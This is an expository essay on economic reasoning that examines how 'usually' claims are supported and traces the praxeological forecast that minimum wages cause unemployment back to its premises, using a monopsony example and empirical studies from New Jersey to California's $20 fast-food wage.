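Some kinds of preference rule out circles. Suppose the friends are choosing between three room temperatures, and each likes a temperature less the further it is from their favourite. Nobody then ranks the middle temperature last, so the majorities cannot form a circle. The economist Duncan Black proved a general version of this result in 1948. But we need to know something about people's tastes to tell whether it applies, and its assumption about preferences is much more plausible for temperatures than for dinners.

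### "Prefers more money" and "chooses what pays more"

Two claims about money sound alike:

- Everyone prefers more money, other things being equal.
- People usually choose the option that pays more.

The claim that people prefer more money compares options that differ only in the amount of money. It is true of nearly everyone, with exceptions such as monks who have taken a vow of poverty. But options in real life nearly always differ in other ways.

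Suppose ten people are each selling a piano. A dealer offers each of them £100 more than a neighbour whose daughter wants to learn to play. All ten would take the extra money if nothing else were at stake, but to let the girl have the piano they would give up at most £0, £10, £20, £50, £80, £120, £150, £200, £300 and £500 respectively. Five of them therefore sell to the dealer. Their liking for money would be the same if he offered a different amount, but two would sell to him if he offered £15 more, and eight would if he offered £250 more.

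In general, a seller chooses the dealer if the extra payment *m* is larger than the sum *k* that would just make up for disappointing the girl. Saying that everyone prefers more money means only that *m* counts in the dealer's favour. To find out what people usually do, we need to know how *k* varies from person to person, which depends on how many of them have a competing motive and how strong it is.

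"Usually" does not imply the tendency either. People who didn't care about money might still usually sell to the dealer if he was the only buyer with a van. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes philosophers who take a qualified law to describe what *normally* happens from those who take it to describe ideal conditions that may rarely occur. A law about ideal conditions can be true even if most actual cases don't fit it.

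In the prisoner's dilemma experiments that Sally combined, players chose the option that paid them more only about half the time, but this isn't evidence that they disliked money.

### What supports a "usually" claim

Hausman notes that if we read economic laws as claims about frequency, we have to say which group we mean and then measure how often the law holds in it. He knew of no measurements of how often people have all they want of a good, or how often firms do not try to maximise profits. The experiments on transitivity counted intransitive choices, but mostly among students choosing between gambles.

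The group may consist of people or of choices. Suppose a shop has 100 customers. Ninety of them buy the cheap soap once a month, and the other ten, who are hotel managers, buy the expensive soap 100 times a month. Then 90% of customers choose the cheap soap, but about 92% of purchases are of the expensive one. "People usually buy the cheap soap" is therefore true if we count customers but false if we count purchases, and a manufacturer probably cares more about purchases.

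Once a researcher has defined the group, she needs a sample that represents it. If she draws 1,000 people at random from a city and 700 of them choose the higher offer, the figure for the whole city is probably within about three percentage points of 70%. If only 500 of the 1,000 reply and 350 of them choose the higher offer, that is still 70% of the replies, but the share of the full sample could be anywhere from 35% to 85%, depending on what the others would have chosen. To narrow the range, she has to assume that the people who did not reply resemble those who did, or find out whether they do. The Dutch study of consistency had an advantage over most studies because it used a representative panel.

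Finally, she needs a reason to expect the same frequency elsewhere. Mill warned that a cause may not have the same tendency in another country or age, and that we have to go back to the premises and redo the analysis. English economists usually assumed that labourers, capitalists and landlords were three separate classes, all free to bargain. Mill pointed out that their conclusions did not hold where the labourers were slaves, or where the state owned almost all the land, as in India. He added that it was often easy to put the new premises into the old argument.

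Mill's tendencies are most useful here. He treated a statement such as "most people in this profession do so" as a starting point, and thought we learn how far it holds only by connecting it to its causes. The two centipede experiments on chess players had almost opposite results, so we can't predict from the frequencies alone what a third group of chess players would do. If the players who passed did so because they were used to making deals with one another, a forecaster should find out how well the next group of players know each other.

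## The minimum wage: one forecast traced to its premises

Mill's advice to go back to the premises is useful for one of the most disputed forecasts in economics, that a legal minimum wage puts people out of work. Praxeologists hold that they can deduce this forecast. Other economists have checked it against employment figures for nearly a century and still disagree.

### The argument

In *Human Action*, Mises argued roughly as follows:

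1. Employers compete for workers, so wages tend towards what the last worker hired adds to her employer's income.
2. At that wage, everyone who wants a job finds one.
3. If a law requires a higher wage, some workers cost more than they bring in.
4. Employers lose money on those workers and dismiss them.
5. The workers cannot get their jobs back by accepting less, because the law forbids it.

Rothbard made the same argument in *Man, Economy, and State with Power and Market* (Mises Institute), adding that the further the minimum is above the free-market wage, the higher unemployment will be. *The Minimum Wage Law* (Borodkin and Block, 2023) compares economists who deny the conclusion to mathematicians who reject the Pythagorean theorem.

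An article from the Mises Institute gives a shorter version of the argument. A minimum wage of $10 doesn't oblige anyone to hire anybody, and only forbids people to work for $9.99 or less, so the article concludes, as "a matter of pure logic", that it is an unemployment law. The premise is true by definition. But people who are forbidden to sign some contracts may sign others instead, and we can't deduce how many they will sign. A ban on selling eggs in boxes of fewer than six would forbid some sales and require none, yet people might end up buying more eggs.

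### What the argument needs

The longer argument is better, but it needs at least these premises:

| Premise | Status |
|---|---|
| The market wage is the one at which everyone who wants a job gets one | Definitional |
| The legal minimum is above the market wage | Stipulated in the theorem, empirical for any actual law |
| Employers obey the law | Empirical |
| The law covers nearly all jobs | Empirical |
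| Employers don't keep workers who cost more than they bring in | Deduced from the pursuit of profit, which is empirical |
| Employers have no power over wages, so the last worker hired brings in about what she earns | Deduced from the free entry of new employers, which is empirical |
| Higher pay doesn't make workers productive enough to cover its cost | Empirical |
| Customers won't pay enough more to cover it | Empirical |
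| Employers don't save the money on hours, benefits or working conditions instead | Empirical |

Mises stated two of these himself. He wrote that the unemployment lasts only as long as the government succeeds in enforcing its decree. He also wrote that if a minimum covers only some occupations, workers who lose their jobs move to occupations it doesn't cover and push wages down there. Even on his account, therefore, a law that covers one industry need not cause lasting unemployment.

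The last three premises matter because small adjustments can add up. Suppose a café worker earns $18 an hour and brings in $18 an hour after all other costs, and her employer must now pay her $20. The employer seems to lose $2 an hour. But suppose also that staff usually leave after 1,000 hours and each cost $2,000 to replace, or $2 per hour worked. If better pay makes them stay twice as long, the replacement cost falls to $1 an hour. If the worker serves 20 customers an hour and each pays five cents more, the extra $1 covers the rest of the loss.

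Borodkin and Block answer such examples with an argument they call "coulda – woulda". They say that if higher prices or better equipment would have raised profits, employers would have introduced them already. This holds for a firm whose circumstances haven't changed, but the minimum wage changes them. No employer would choose to pay an extra $2 to save $1 on recruitment, but one who is legally required to pay the $2 still saves the $1. Similarly, a café that raises its prices alone may lose customers to the café next door, but it will lose fewer if the café next door has to pay its staff more too.

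Borodkin and Block accept that employers may cut pensions, health insurance or air conditioning, and suggest that this may be why some studies found no fall in employment. This fits Mises's observation that an employer cares about the total cost of a worker, not her take-home pay. But if employers recover the whole cost of the higher wage through such cuts, a study that found no job losses was right.

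### A town with one employer

The premise about employers' power over wages is the most disputed. Economists call a market with one dominant employer a monopsony. Suppose a cannery is the only employer in a remote town, and each worker adds £12 an hour to its income. One person in the town would work for £1 an hour, a second would want £2, a third £3, and so on. The cannery has to pay everyone the same wage, so to hire *L* workers it must pay each of them £*L* an hour.

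The sixth worker costs the cannery £11, because she gets £6 and the five people already there each get £1 more. She adds £12, so she is worth hiring. The seventh would cost £7 plus £1 for each of the other six, which is £13, so the cannery stops at six workers and pays each of them £6.

Now suppose the law requires at least £9. Hiring a seventh worker no longer means giving the others a rise, because they all get £9 already. Each worker up to the ninth costs £9 and adds £12, so the cannery hires nine. A tenth would want £10, and the other nine would need another £1 each, so she would cost £19.

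| Legal minimum | Workers hired | Wage | Income minus wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | £6 | £36 |
| £9 | 9 | £9 | £27 |
| £11 | 11 | £11 | £11 |
| £13 | 0 | – | £0 |

At £9, everyone who wants to work for that wage has a job. Any minimum above £12 ends all employment. Everyone in this town acts for a purpose, and the cannery makes as much profit as it can, so the forecast doesn't follow from those premises. Rothbard's addition is also false here for any minimum from £6 to £12, although he is right about minimums above £12.

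Mises accepted the same reasoning for a monopolist seller, agreeing that a legal *maximum* price between the competitive price and the monopoly price could increase production. But he denied that employers could be in the cannery's position for long. A newcomer could offer £7 and still make £5 on each worker. Others would outbid him until the wage reached £12, and a minimum of £9 would then have no effect. Mises concluded that employers can hold wages down only where an institutional barrier, such as a licence, keeps newcomers out.

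This is a good argument if newcomers do arrive. Suppose, though, that a second cannery would cost £10 an hour to run before it hired anyone. If competition then pushed wages close to £12, the newcomer could not recover that £10. An investor who foresees this will stay away, even though no law or licence prevents him from building. (In every row of the table except the last, the first cannery can cover the same cost.)

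Borodkin and Block reject monopsony for two other reasons. They call the concept incoherent because they think it relies on comparing different people's satisfactions, but the cannery example compares only numbers of workers and sums of money. They also argue that cleaners and fast-food workers can choose among hundreds of thousands of employers. This objection is more serious, but a particular cleaner's alternatives are limited to the jobs she knows about, can travel to and would like as much as her own. An employer has some power over wages if a small pay cut would lose him only some of his staff, and how many would leave is an empirical question.

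### New Jersey, 1992

In April 1992 New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, and neighbouring Pennsylvania did not. David Card and Alan Krueger surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and eastern Pennsylvania before the rise and again later that year. In a 1994 article, they reported that average employment rose from 20.4 to 21.0 full-time-equivalent workers in the New Jersey restaurants and fell from 23.3 to 21.2 in the Pennsylvania ones. Compared with Pennsylvania, New Jersey had gained nearly three workers per restaurant.

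Most of that gain comes from the fall in Pennsylvania. The gain is an effect of the law only if New Jersey's restaurants would have shrunk without it as Pennsylvania's did, and nobody could observe whether they would have.

David Neumark and William Wascher then collected payroll records from more than 200 restaurants and reported in 2000 that New Jersey's employment had *fallen* by about 4% relative to Pennsylvania's. Card and Krueger replied the same year with official payroll data, which showed little or no effect.

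### 138 increases

In 2019 Doruk Cengiz, Arindrajit Dube and two colleagues studied 138 increases in state minimum wages between 1979 and 2016. They counted jobs paying just below and just above the new minimum, and compared each state with others that had not raised their minimum wage. In one version of their analysis, the number of jobs paying up to $4 less than the new minimum fell by an amount equal to about 1.7% of total employment. The number paying up to $5 more rose by almost exactly as much, which suggested that workers had received a raise and kept their jobs.

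Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez (2026), in *Modern Difference-in-Differences, Same Old Answer*, reran this analysis with nearly the same data and got a different result. Cengiz and colleagues had divided the number of jobs by the state's current population. That ratio may not change if people leave the state as jobs disappear. When Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez held population constant and counted jobs at all wages, they found that total employment fell by 0.6%, or by 1.3% if small states counted as much as large ones. Restaurant employment fell by 0.9–2.0%, depending on the method.

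In the version that counts small states equally, many of the lost jobs had paid over $5 more than the new minimum. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez point to firm closures, which would eliminate well-paid jobs too. But these states may also have been growing more slowly for reasons unrelated to the minimum wage.

Wiltshire, McPherson and colleagues (2023) studied the gradual rise to a $15 minimum wage in *Minimum Wage Effects and Monopsony Explanations*. They compared counties with weighted mixtures of other counties that had followed a similar path. Pay in fast-food restaurants rose substantially and employment did not fall. Workers also left their jobs less often, and wages at McDonald's rose faster than prices. Wiltshire and colleagues interpret both findings as signs that employers had power over wages.

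### California's $20

On 1 April 2024 California raised the minimum wage from $16 to $20 an hour for workers at large fast-food chains, and left it at $16 for other restaurants. The Cato Institute calls this one of the largest one-time increases in American history, and estimates that it raised fast-food pay by about 8% relative to the rest of the country. Pay rose much less than the 25% increase in the minimum, partly because many workers already earned more than $16. Capital & Main's *Economist Michael Reich on Why California Fast-Food Wages Can Rise* mentions that some local minimums were already close to $20. Even so, the new minimum was about 77% of the state's median hourly wage, so if minimum wages reduce employment, this one should have reduced it.

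*Did California's Fast Food Minimum Wage Reduce Employment?* (Clemens, Edwards and Meer, 2025) used official payroll counts to compare California's fast-food sector with that of other states. Between September 2023 and September 2024, employment in California fell by 2.7% relative to the other states, or by 3.2% after adjustment for earlier trends. The median estimate was a loss of 18,000 jobs. A revised version, *Employment Effects of California's Fast Food Minimum Wage* (Clemens, Edwards and colleagues, 2025), estimated the loss after one year at 3% using the same counts and 1.5% using a second official source. After two years, the estimated loss was about 3.5% with either source.

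Dube (2026), in *Labor Market Effects of California's $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage*, used largely the same official sources but reached a milder conclusion. Dube estimated that pay rose by about 7%, but the estimated effect on jobs depended on the comparison. A conventional comparison with other states implies that employment fell by about 0.19% for each 1% rise in pay, or 1.3% altogether. When Dube reweighted the other states to match California's path before the law, the estimated loss shrank to about 0.3%.

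Michael Reich, of the University of California, Berkeley, and Denis Sosinskiy reported in April 2026 that employment did not fall, average weekly pay rose by 11%, and prices rose by about 1.5%, or six cents on a $4 item. According to Fortune (2026), their data include pay figures from Glassdoor and Square, mobile-phone locations showing how many workers entered restaurants, and prices from DoorDash. Capital & Main quotes Reich calling the results "pretty much the same" as in their earlier work. Phone locations measure employment less directly than payroll records, but the researchers did not have to rely on the official counts that the other teams used.

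The price premise is clearly false to some extent. *The Effects of California's $20 Fast Food Minimum Wage on Prices* (Clemens, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger increase, of 3.3–3.6%, in the price of eating out in four Californian metropolitan areas. This figure includes full-service restaurants.

Dube also found that workers left their jobs much less often after the law took effect, as one would expect if employers had power over wages. This evidence is not decisive, because the law covered only large chains. Someone earning $20 at one of them had a good reason to stay even if employers had competed perfectly before.

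Estimates of the job losses under this law range from zero to about 3.5%. All of them are hard to reconcile with Borodkin and Block's claim that a minimum wage raises nobody's pay, "at least not in equilibrium". Rothbard, by contrast, deduced that the workers who keep their jobs earn more. If pay rose by 8% and employment fell by 3.5%, fast-food workers as a group earned about 4% more (1.08 × 0.965 ≈ 1.04), assuming their hours did not change. Whether that gain is worth the lost jobs is a value judgment that we can't derive from the deduction or the figures.

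### Can statistics refute a deduced law?

Komendarczyk and colleagues hold that a study is flawed if it fails to detect unemployment among workers whose productivity is below the minimum. In their view, empirical work can illustrate the law but not test it. Borodkin and Block tell researchers who find no job losses to "try harder", since the losses may appear only after the period studied. Losses are sometimes delayed in this way, as when one of the two Californian estimates by Clemens and colleagues more than doubled in the second year.

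The formal system does not support this confidence. It does not yet include production, exchange or money, so none of its theorems is a law about wages. An employer who cares only about profit will not keep a worker who is certain to cost more than she brings in. But researchers in California counted jobs in a whole industry, and forecasting that number requires knowing how many such workers there are once prices, staff turnover and benefits have adjusted.

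The best defence of the praxeologists' position is that their law compares employment with what it would otherwise have been. If a state has 100,000 fast-food jobs before a minimum wage and 105,000 afterwards, the increase doesn't refute the law, because without the minimum there might have been 110,000. Rothbard made the same point about interest rates when he wrote that statistics "cannot describe possible but unrealized events", a passage the economist George Selgin quotes in a reply to Horwitz, in *The Empirics of Austrian Economics*. Hülsmann (2003), in *Facts and Counterfactuals in Economic Law*, built a method on such comparisons, which he thought would free economic laws from the condition that other things stay equal.

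Some fellow Austrians were not persuaded. *The Role of Empirical Assumptions in Economic Analysis* (Stringham and Gonzales, 2009) found that many of Hülsmann's laws were inexact, incorrect or true only with further assumptions. *In Counterfactuals We're All Dead* (2012) argues that his method still relies on a broad "other things being equal" clause.

The defence rules out simple before-and-after comparisons, but it doesn't make the forecast true. The cannery example already compares outcomes in the same town at the same moment, and the cannery employs nine people with the minimum wage but would have employed six without it. The forecast still needs the premise about employers' power.

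What would have happened without a particular law is also an empirical question. Card and Krueger used Pennsylvania's restaurants to answer it for New Jersey, and Dube used the reweighted states for California. The gap between Dube's two estimates shows that such comparisons can go wrong. But if nobody could know what would otherwise have happened, praxeologists could not know that California lost any jobs either. They could say only that if every premise in the table held there, the state lost jobs. Selgin similarly objects to Rothbard that if statistics cannot show how much difference a cause made, we cannot tell whether the difference was trivial.

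Borodkin and Block also cite studies that did find job losses, and call the economists who wrote them "more sensible". Those studies rely on control groups too. A finding of job losses can support the law only if a finding of no losses could have counted against it.

Horwitz, who defends Mises, takes a more moderate view. He accepts that no evidence could overturn a small core of economics, but holds that any claim about policy also depends on contingent claims about how people behave and on whether the theory's assumptions apply.

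That seems right, and Mises's comparison with geometry supports it. If a surveyor measures an enormous triangle and its angles add up to more than 180 degrees, either he has made a mistake or the ground is curved and Euclid's theorem doesn't apply to it. Neither possibility refutes Euclid. If other surveyors with different instruments get the same result, curved ground becomes the better explanation. In the same way, a study that finds no job losses leaves the deduction valid. Either the study has gone wrong, perhaps because its comparison group was poor, or at least one premise was false in that place.

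How much such a study should change an economist's mind depends on how sure she was of the premises. Suppose she is 90% sure that a certain minimum wage eliminated many jobs. Suppose also that a study has a 20% chance of finding no losses if it did, and an 80% chance if it did not. She should be about 69% sure after one study that finds no losses, and about 12% sure after three with independent errors. If she had started at 100%, no number of studies would change her mind, but starting there is reasonable only if every premise in the table is certain. In California the errors are probably not independent, since Dube used the same official counts as Clemens and colleagues.
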